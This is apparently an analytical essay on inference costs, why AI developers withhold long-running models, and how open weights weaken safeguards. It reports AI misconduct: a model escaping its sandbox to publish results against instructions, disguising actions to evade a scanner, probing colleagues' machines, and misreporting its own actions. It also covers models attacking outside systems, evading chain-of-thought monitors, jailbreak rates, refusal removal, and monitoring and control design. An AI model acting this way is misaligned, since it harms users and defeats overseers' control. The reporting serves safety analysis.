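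A customer can't make a single chain of reasoning much faster by renting more GPUs. Zhao and colleagues calculated the limit for DeepSeek-V3 on the network DeepSeek used. The experts sit on different GPUs, and each token's data has to travel to nine of them and back in every layer. In the ideal case, this takes about 0.24 milliseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers, so the model can produce at most 67 tokens a second. A much faster network would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens a second. A small draft model can also guess several tokens ahead, and the main model can then check them all in one pass. Epoch AI finds that this can triple the speed at which the model writes.

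Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows what chains that run at 50 tokens a second would cost at those prices, as well as the 2.31 billion tokens that NVIDIA's Nemotron system used at the 2026 mathematical olympiad.

| Job | Tokens | At $10 per million | At $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
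| One chain for 1 hour | 180,000 | $1.80 | $3.60 |
| One chain for 5 hours | 900,000 | $9 | $18 |
| 100 chains for 5 hours | 90 million | $900 | $1,800 |
| The Nemotron olympiad run | 2.31 billion | $23,100 | $46,200 |

Parallel attempts account for most of the cost, while running time alone adds little. Using a better model can save more money than reducing either one. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reached the same olympiad score for 12 cents.

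Agents cost more than the table suggests because they often stop to run a program or search for something. Each time the model resumes, the customer pays for all the earlier text again as input. Moonshot charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, 90% less than its usual input price of $2. Suppose an agent stops after every 1,000 tokens. In the first hour it resumes 180 times, with an average of 90,000 earlier tokens each time. The customer pays $3.24 for 16 million cached tokens and $1.80 for the new ones. After five hours, the cached text has cost $81 and the new text $9. Text from the agent's tools would add to both the length and the bill. Developers therefore have good reason to have agents summarise their work and start again from the shorter text, even if some detail is lost.

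Moonshot also sells a version that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price. It makes sense for someone who is waiting for the answer, but is mostly a waste of money for a proof that can run overnight.

### What a private copy needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, according to the Kimi website, so the hardware guides for K3 should also apply to it. At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 TB, but the published files take up 1.56 TB because Moonshot stores some parts at higher precision.

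Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, calculates that eight B300s can hold the model with 743 GB to spare, while eight of the slightly older B200s are about 25 GB short and can't load it. AMD says eight of its MI355X chips, which have about as much memory as B300s, can also run it. H100s have only 80 GB each, and Spheron's configuration needs 32 of them. According to DigitalOcean, these older GPUs have to unpack the four-bit weights as they run, so the four-bit format saves memory but doesn't make the model run faster.

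On 28 November 2026 a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, eight cost $86.80 an hour, $2,083 a day or about $760,000 a year. The cost per token depends almost entirely on how many chains run at once. The figures below again assume 50 tokens a second for each chain.

| Chains running at once | Tokens written per hour | Cost per million tokens |
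|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180,000 | $482 |
| 10 | 1.8 million | $48 |
| 48 | 8.6 million | $10 |

One person with a private server would pay 48 times Moonshot's price. To match that price, the server would need to run 48 chains at once, day and night, or somewhat fewer if the comparison included Moonshot's input charges.

Eight GPUs may not be able to run 48 chains at that speed, because different chains need different experts and the GPUs have to fetch the weights of every expert in use. K3 has 896 experts and sends each token to 16 of them, according to a guide from the hosting company Featherless AI. If the experts were chosen at random, 48 chains would together use about 58% of the experts in a layer at every step.

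This is one reason large installations are more efficient. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for production use, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026). On eight B300s, the weights fill 68% of the memory. On 64, a single copy fills 8%, leaving 23 times as much space for caches with only eight times the GPUs. *FengHuang* (2025) describes large-scale serving systems that give most of their GPU memory to the cache. Sixty-four B300s would cost about $6.1 million a year, so only someone with many users can take advantage of this efficiency.

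### Who can keep the GPUs busy?

A single user has little reason to host a model this large, except for privacy or control. Smaller and older models are more practical. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU, could run the whole of DeepSeek-V3, now two years old, at nearly 20 tokens a second. Running nonstop for three years, the server would produce 1.9 billion tokens at about $5 per million, plus electricity. At two hours a day, the hardware cost would rise to $63 per million tokens. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best model that runs on one GPU scored 23 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that runs on one server scored ten points below it.

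A university has more people to share a server, but their demand varies through the day and year. For $760,000, it could buy 76 billion output tokens from Moonshot. If its own server were busy a quarter of the time, it would have to run about 190 chains at once during those hours to produce as many. Renting for short periods avoids much of the idle time. Eight B300s cost about $4,200 for a 48-hour weekend, which a research group might reasonably spend on one large batch of problems. The group would have to prepare the work in advance and keep the GPUs fully loaded.

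Commercial hosts can pool demand from customers in different time zones and industries. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That averages about 460 million a second, although the models presumably read most of these rather than write them. A host this large can run popular models continuously on large clusters and profit at a price per token that a private owner couldn't match.

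In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common challenge with open models was infrastructure or compute costs, named by 27%. But developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost about as often as those who still used them. The two groups differed in how often they mentioned operational problems. This is consistent with the hosting market, where developers who can't afford a server can usually pay a host to run the same model.

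### Demand is growing faster than the supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Its rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand would almost triple relative to supply each year. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second and the supply from Blackwell GPUs at 500 million to 20 billion. These ranges overlap too much to show whether a shortage had already begun. A shortage would affect long-running agents first, since the supply for long texts is at the low end of the supply range.

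More efficient models could relieve the pressure. Epoch AI expects many people to move to smaller models that do what today's largest ones can, leaving the largest for work that justifies the price. But some prices have already risen. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first list-price increase that Mozilla recorded for an open model.

Memory chips are also scarce. The blogger Alderson notes that the price of one common kind of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. A home server that holds a large model in ordinary memory would therefore cost much more than when Zhao and colleagues wrote. The shortage has continued. In December 2026, Android Authority reported the market researcher IDC's estimate that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of all available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone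 could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). Manufacturers are expanding, but customers were still asking for more after TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, announced up to $56 billion of investment for the year (Scientific American, *What is the AI compute crunch*).

### The bill for OpenAI's October results

The shortage makes it plausible that some closed models are too expensive to offer to the public. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics results are a good test of this because the company disclosed the average computation they used, which was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

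*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. One chain at 50 tokens a second would produce only 540,000 tokens in three hours, so even the low estimate implies a faster model or several chains at once. The dollar figures also imply an expensive model, at $50 to $100 per million tokens if the low cost goes with the low token count and the high cost with the high count. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, the same tokens would cost $10 to $200.

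OpenAI's price for Pro also suggests that its own costs are lower. A Pro subscription costs $200 a month, according to Epoch AI, and there is a $100 version with less usage. If three hours of thinking cost OpenAI $100 to $1,000, a $200 subscriber would use up the fee within six hours of thinking. The company could afford that only if most subscribers used the service very little. Leech and colleagues' figure is probably closer to a retail price than to the cost of running the GPUs.

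The three hours are an average over the 372 results, and in its announcement OpenAI doesn't mention the computation spent on the rest of the 4,000 or so problems. If every problem took as much computation as the average success, OpenAI used about 32 hours of Pro thinking per result, which would cost between $1,100 and $10,800 at Leech and colleagues' prices. The whole project would have cost $400,000 to $4 million.

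Failures could easily have cost more than successes, because a search that finds nothing tends to run until it reaches a limit. The Nemotron system used over two-thirds of its olympiad tokens on such searches. But OpenAI may have stopped most of its attempts early.

Some results may also have cost far more than the average. OpenAI said that its best-known result, an advance towards the Riemann Hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far longer than three hours. If the average includes that result, it cost at most about $372,000, which is what all 372 results would cost together at three hours each, or 1,116 hours in total.

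Earlier announcements disclosed less. OpenAI put the cost of its ten August results at under $2,000 each, at the token prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, as Willison reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), but it didn't report its failures. A paper by Epoch AI describes solutions announced in this way as "a numerator without a denominator". The October release gave the total number of attempts, but not how much computation the failed ones used.

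### Does cost explain why closed models stay unreleased?

These numbers make cost a poor explanation for withholding the October model. Many universities and companies would pay $1,000, or even $10,000, for a serious attempt at an important problem. OpenAI could charge enough to cover the computation and let customers decide which problems are worth it. In October, OpenAI said it was "working to responsibly release" the model and didn't cite the expense.

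Capacity is a better argument for a slow or limited release. Suppose a million subscribers each gave the model one three-hour problem a day. At 1 million to 20 million tokens per problem, the model would have to generate 12 million to 230 million tokens a second. That is 2% to 46% of what Epoch AI estimated all those Blackwell GPUs could generate for users with long texts at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have to take GPUs from training and research, or from its other customers. Total capacity has grown since then, but so have the other demands on it.

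Developers can already manage demand for a model without withholding it. They can set a high price, though this favours rich customers over those with the most interesting problems. They can also set quotas. Hamy (2026), in *How Much OpenCode + GPT 5.6 Usage Do You Get*, describes using 75% of a weekly allowance in three days on the $100 Pro plan. Anthropic has reduced its quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. Long reasoning is better suited to off-peak hours than ordinary chat is, since nobody needs to sit and wait for it.

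A limit on each task would also prevent a single customer from running up a very large bill. When Epoch AI tests agents on open mathematical conjectures, it stops each attempt at $300 or 72 hours, whichever comes first. A developer could set a similar limit and let customers pay to continue if the partial results looked promising.

The cost of running a model does little to explain why a developer doesn't publish the weights, because a company that publishes them doesn't have to run the model for anyone. Other hosts can buy the GPUs, and users can choose how much to spend. The developer must have other reasons for withholding the weights, such as competition or safety.

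If the weights were published, users would still have to pay for the computation, though competition among hosts might bring the price closer to cost. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges for its GPT models is gross margin. If that is right, and other hosts were as efficient as OpenAI, publishing the weights could at most halve the bill, for example from $10,000 to $5,000 for a single run.

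## Why do developers hold back long-running models?

OpenAI did not cite cost when it withheld its October mathematics model. Developers usually give two other reasons for holding back long-running models. The first is that a model working unattended for days may do things nobody asked for, including some that ordinary tests don't reveal. The second is that it may be so good at finding security flaws that its developer doesn't want outsiders using it. Sceptics add that secrecy protects a commercial lead and that talk of danger is good publicity. OpenAI has documented one case of unwanted behaviour in unusual detail.

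### The model behind the unit-distance result

The internal model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 was built to work on its own for very long periods. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when some of the company's staff used the model, it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed, even though the use was limited and monitored.

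One incident happened during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which call for submissions on the public website GitHub. Its sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at that point, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and submitted its entry.

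OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. Sharing a faster training method hurt nobody, but a customer's private data would have been just as hard to take back.

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the evaluation server. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised its actions until the scanner no longer detected them. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought. Anyone reading either would have noticed, but the scanner checked one action at a time.

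### The pause and the return

OpenAI stopped using the model internally and turned the incidents into new tests. When the model improved on those tests, it also behaved better in real use. This is encouraging, because a model can easily learn to pass a test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. But tests built from past incidents mostly cover the kinds of failure people have already seen.

The company also trained the model to remember instructions, which its earlier models remembered less well as runs got longer. After this training, the model followed its instructions for longer.

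A new monitor checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily than before.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running it again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though the company gave no figures. OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one case, after a resource disappeared, the model started exploring other machines for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to clear stuck processes with a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on that machine, but the command timed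 out.

Calling these actions minor seems to understate them a little, since two of them did no damage partly because they failed. The replay is also an imperfect test because the model behaves somewhat randomly, so a clean run could be luck.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, as of 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned them to interrupt people less often.

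### Why length makes a model harder to trust

If a model does something it shouldn't on one step in 10,000, and the steps are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that it does so at least once in a run.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one unwanted action |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

An error rate that nobody would notice in a chat is unacceptable in a run that lasts for days. To reduce the chance of an error in a 10,000-step run to 1%, the developer would have to cut the error rate to one in a million steps.

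The steps in a real run aren't independent. A model is more likely to cause trouble when something blocks it, and a persistent model responds to a block by trying again. Repeated attempts make it more likely to escape its sandbox, just as they make it more likely to solve a mathematics problem. If each try has a 2% chance of finding a gap in the sandbox, a model that tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of getting out.

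Checking each step separately isn't enough, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. A coding assistant routinely opens files and connects to websites. If it opens a confidential file and later sends part of it to a website, that is a leak, but checking only the second step may not reveal where the text came from.

Models can also stop following their instructions during long runs. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes over four million tokens in a day, while an instruction not to publish anything may take up only twenty tokens at the start. OpenAI didn't explain why this happened to its models. One possible cause is that agents summarise their work to save memory and money, and a summary can leave out the instruction.

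Testing for rare failures takes many runs. If a model gets through N test runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N, so it takes 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%. Those runs take 50 hours in total if each lasts ten minutes, but nearly two and a half years if each lasts three days.

The tester can do all 300 long runs in parallel and finish in three days. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, the 3.9 billion tokens would cost only about $39,000, plus the charges for rereading earlier text. Reviewing the output is much harder, because one person would need about a century of full-time work to read it all. Other models therefore have to do most of the reviewing, and they make mistakes too. After any substantial retraining, the developer has to repeat both the runs and the review.

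The tests must also resemble real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

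Four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Both results can be right because the tests put the model in different situations, so a developer can't rely on its own tests alone, however good the scores. The institute's result is harder to interpret because Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the result concerning because Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real.

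Monitors are also more likely to interrupt long runs with false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one step in 10,000 would interrupt 63% of 10,000-step runs. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task ends.

### Stopping a run in time

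In early July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' cybersecurity abilities with reduced safeguards. The models broke out of isolation and compromised parts of the company's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The model mainly responsible was a research model the company had no plans to release.

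OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the run. The monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors.

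On 20 September, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have kept it off the open internet. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. At 50 tokens a second, one agent can write 450,000 tokens in that time. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

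*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to the article, OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and reviews both the model and its safeguards before a model moves to the next stage. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet think alignment (training a model to act as its developer intends) can prevent harm alone. A central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

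When OpenAI moves a model from isolation to internal use, the model gets access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to depend much more on the model behaving well. Public release adds users who try to misuse it.

Some of this monitoring depends on models revealing their intentions in their chain of thought, and they may do this less reliably in the future. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

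### The decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had dropped the release because the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

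The two faults are worse together, especially in a long run. Someone who comes back after eight hours can't check every action and has to rely on the model's report. If the model exceeded its instructions and the report leaves that out, the user won't know there is anything to fix.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and disobedience may not always increase together. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was both more capable and better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, so better training can apparently improve both capability and behaviour.

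OpenAI kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Customers therefore waited a month or two longer for a better model, and OpenAI never released GPT-6.1.

### Skills that developers don't want to hand out

A model that obeys its user can still be dangerous if the user is a criminal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI abilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. These tasks take sustained work, so a model that can keep going for days has an obvious advantage.

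GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, and the company delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting help from Astra at least once, so OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts.

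OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Selected organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

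Anthropic had faced a similar choice earlier in the year with Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that the model was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic then gave it to selected partners rather than the public. By the end of July, Anthropic had used it to find weaknesses in cryptography, spending $100,000 on tokens, according to Willison.

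More serious findings followed. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that the two companies had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found, had told the US government about them, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. It also says that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the discoveries concern cryptography now in use.

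Days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of cryptography, meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers found that it doesn't break the US standards. So Anthropic doesn't keep all its cryptographic results secret, and in this case what it published was much less dangerous than what it held back.

Restricting a dangerous finding does little good if anyone can ask a public model to find it again, so developers also have a reason to restrict the model. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If other developers are only months behind, holding a model back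 gives people a few months to replace the weak cryptography, and the delay has little value unless they do so.

Governments sometimes ask for delays too. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

### Is it really about safety?

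A company has good commercial reasons for holding back a strong model. It can use the model for its own research while rivals can neither use it nor train on its outputs. Calling a model too dangerous to release also suggests that it is very powerful. Willison described Anthropic's and OpenAI's summer announcements as a chance to "flex", and OpenAI did announce its model's mathematical success in May but waited until July to announce the same model's failures.

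A chip shortage could also mean that a developer loses less by delaying its next model out of caution, because it already can't serve all its customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra had used up so much capacity.

Some models stay internal because they aren't products. OpenAI said the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematical olympiad belonged to an internal research track separate from GPT-5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone*.

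Commercial motives do not easily explain the pauses. A company protecting its lead would keep a strong model from the public but let its own researchers use it as much as possible. OpenAI cut off its own staff's access to the unit-distance model and later stopped some of its most important training. It says that tightening security in its research environments caused great cost and delay.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although it was the company's most dangerous model so far in the wrong hands, but scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was even more capable but less well behaved. Neither an interest only in sales nor a wish to hoard its best work would explain why the company released one and scrapped the other.

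Seeking publicity is also a poor explanation for scrapping GPT-6.1, since being dishonest about its own actions doesn't make a model more appealing to customers. Jackson points out that the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Outsiders have confirmed some of the danger. Hugging Face was attacked, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on that incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim, reported later that month in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026),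 that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Companies compete to look safest, so their statements about their own safety deserve some suspicion.

According to Jackson, OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The public also has little information about GPT-6.1 beyond the company's description of its own tests.

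The length of the delays is some evidence that developers are not holding these models back permanently. The model that solved ten open problems in August was "an internal version of Astra", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the public model with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI has therefore essentially released the August model, although the public version has extra safeguards and may differ in other ways. The unit-distance model had returned only to limited internal use by July, and OpenAI gave no release date.

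Safety seems to best explain the pauses and the scrapping of GPT-6.1. Commercial interest explains more of the secrecy about training methods and chains of thought. If a developer delays a model in future, seeing what ends the delay would help show the reason for it. A company protecting its lead has less reason to wait once a rival releases an equally good model, whereas a company worried about safety should wait until its own model passes the tests.

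Outsiders can judge whether a developer held back a model for safety reasons only if they know which tests the model had to pass. On the day the GPT-6.1 news broke, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Developers would find it much harder to present a commercial delay as a safety decision if they also published the required scores before testing and let outsiders run some of the tests.

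## What changes once the weights are public?

When OpenAI's unit-distance model misbehaved, the company could withdraw and fix it because every copy ran on machines OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes its weights can still withdraw or fix the model on its own service, but that doesn't change the copies other people have.

### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On someone else's copy |
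|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model knows | Survives until somebody supplies the missing material |
| Refusal training | The developer can keep improving it | Comes with the weights, but more training can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover every user | Present only if whoever runs the copy wants them |
| Monitoring | Covers every account | The developer sees nothing |
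| Account bans | Cut off a user | There is no account to ban |
| Recall of a faulty version | Takes effect for everyone | Old copies keep working |

Filters and monitors are separate programs that run alongside the model, so they aren't in the downloaded files. A company that hosts an open model for customers can add its own. Someone who wants to misuse the model can look for a host that doesn't, or run it privately.

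Refusal training does come with the files, because it changes the weights. But it mostly changes how the model responds and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so more training can undo it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers did this to gpt-oss-120b shortly before the company published it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and its general abilities stayed intact. Most people wouldn't have to do the training themselves, since "uncensored" versions of many open models are already available to download.

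Often it is enough to bypass a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Even at 64%, three independent tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

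Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but others also describe getting past the safeguards of earlier open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the testers' hacking tasks, and that they got round the refusals by asking again.

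The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak for all users at once after learning of it. Developers can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working for as long as anyone keeps them.

A developer also can't fix other faults in copies that people have already downloaded. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Zhipu can correct this in its next model, and most users will probably switch because they want a model that follows their instructions. A criminal with a working copy of the old model has no reason to switch, and removing the files from the download site wouldn't stop people from sharing their copies.

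Size is still an obstacle to running a private copy, because GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters and needs an expensive server. But Zhipu also makes a lighter version, GLM-5.3-flash, which the blogger jyn thinks almost anyone with some savings could run day and night.

### Ability keeps growing after release

Developers test a model before release with a fixed budget of time or tokens. A reasoning model's score depends heavily on that budget, and anyone with the weights can choose a larger one later. The table shows results on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, from Tabbit's summary of Zhipu's figures.

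| Model | Tasks completed in 2 hours | In 6 hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 247 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 | 36% |

A tester who stopped GLM-5.3 after two hours would have missed a fifth of what it could do in six, and an attacker could run it for even longer. The closed models gained at least as much from the extra time, so longer runs don't close the gap between open and closed models. But the existence of a better closed model doesn't make a hospital's computers any safer from an attack that uses GLM-5.3.

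Low prices make large token budgets affordable. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack. Before DeepSeek raised its prices in August, that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would have paid for about 71 runs of V4-Pro.

Hacking suits repeated attempts because it is easy to check whether an attack succeeded. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles with a hidden text to find. They estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts offline, for example when searching public code for flaws, but that hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

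Biology has no such check other than doing the experiment. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve its scores.

Tools also make a difference. Much of the gain in the biology experiment came from giving the model a web browser and training it to browse. Users also learn to get more out of the same model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the company's success at finding flaws partly to better models and partly to improvements in how Mozilla steers them and filters their output.

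Further training can add the most. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu told eWeek (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*) that all the improvement came from later training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. According to Tabbit, Zhipu had meant to teach the model to find flaws and was surprised at how quickly it also learned to exploit them.

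A test of GLM-5.2's hacking skills in June, when its weights came out, would have found less than half of what the same base model could do by August. Few outsiders have Zhipu's training environments or GPUs. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's best training methods, but training gpt-oss on 264 puzzles barely improved its hacking. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Removing refusals takes few resources, but adding a large amount of new skill still seems to require a well-resourced developer.

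### Four to seven months behind on hacking

In mid-2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

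The longer test simulated a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it was new.

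AISI trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks, because it has only a few networks and a model can get stuck on them either for lack of hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks also have no defenders watching them. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

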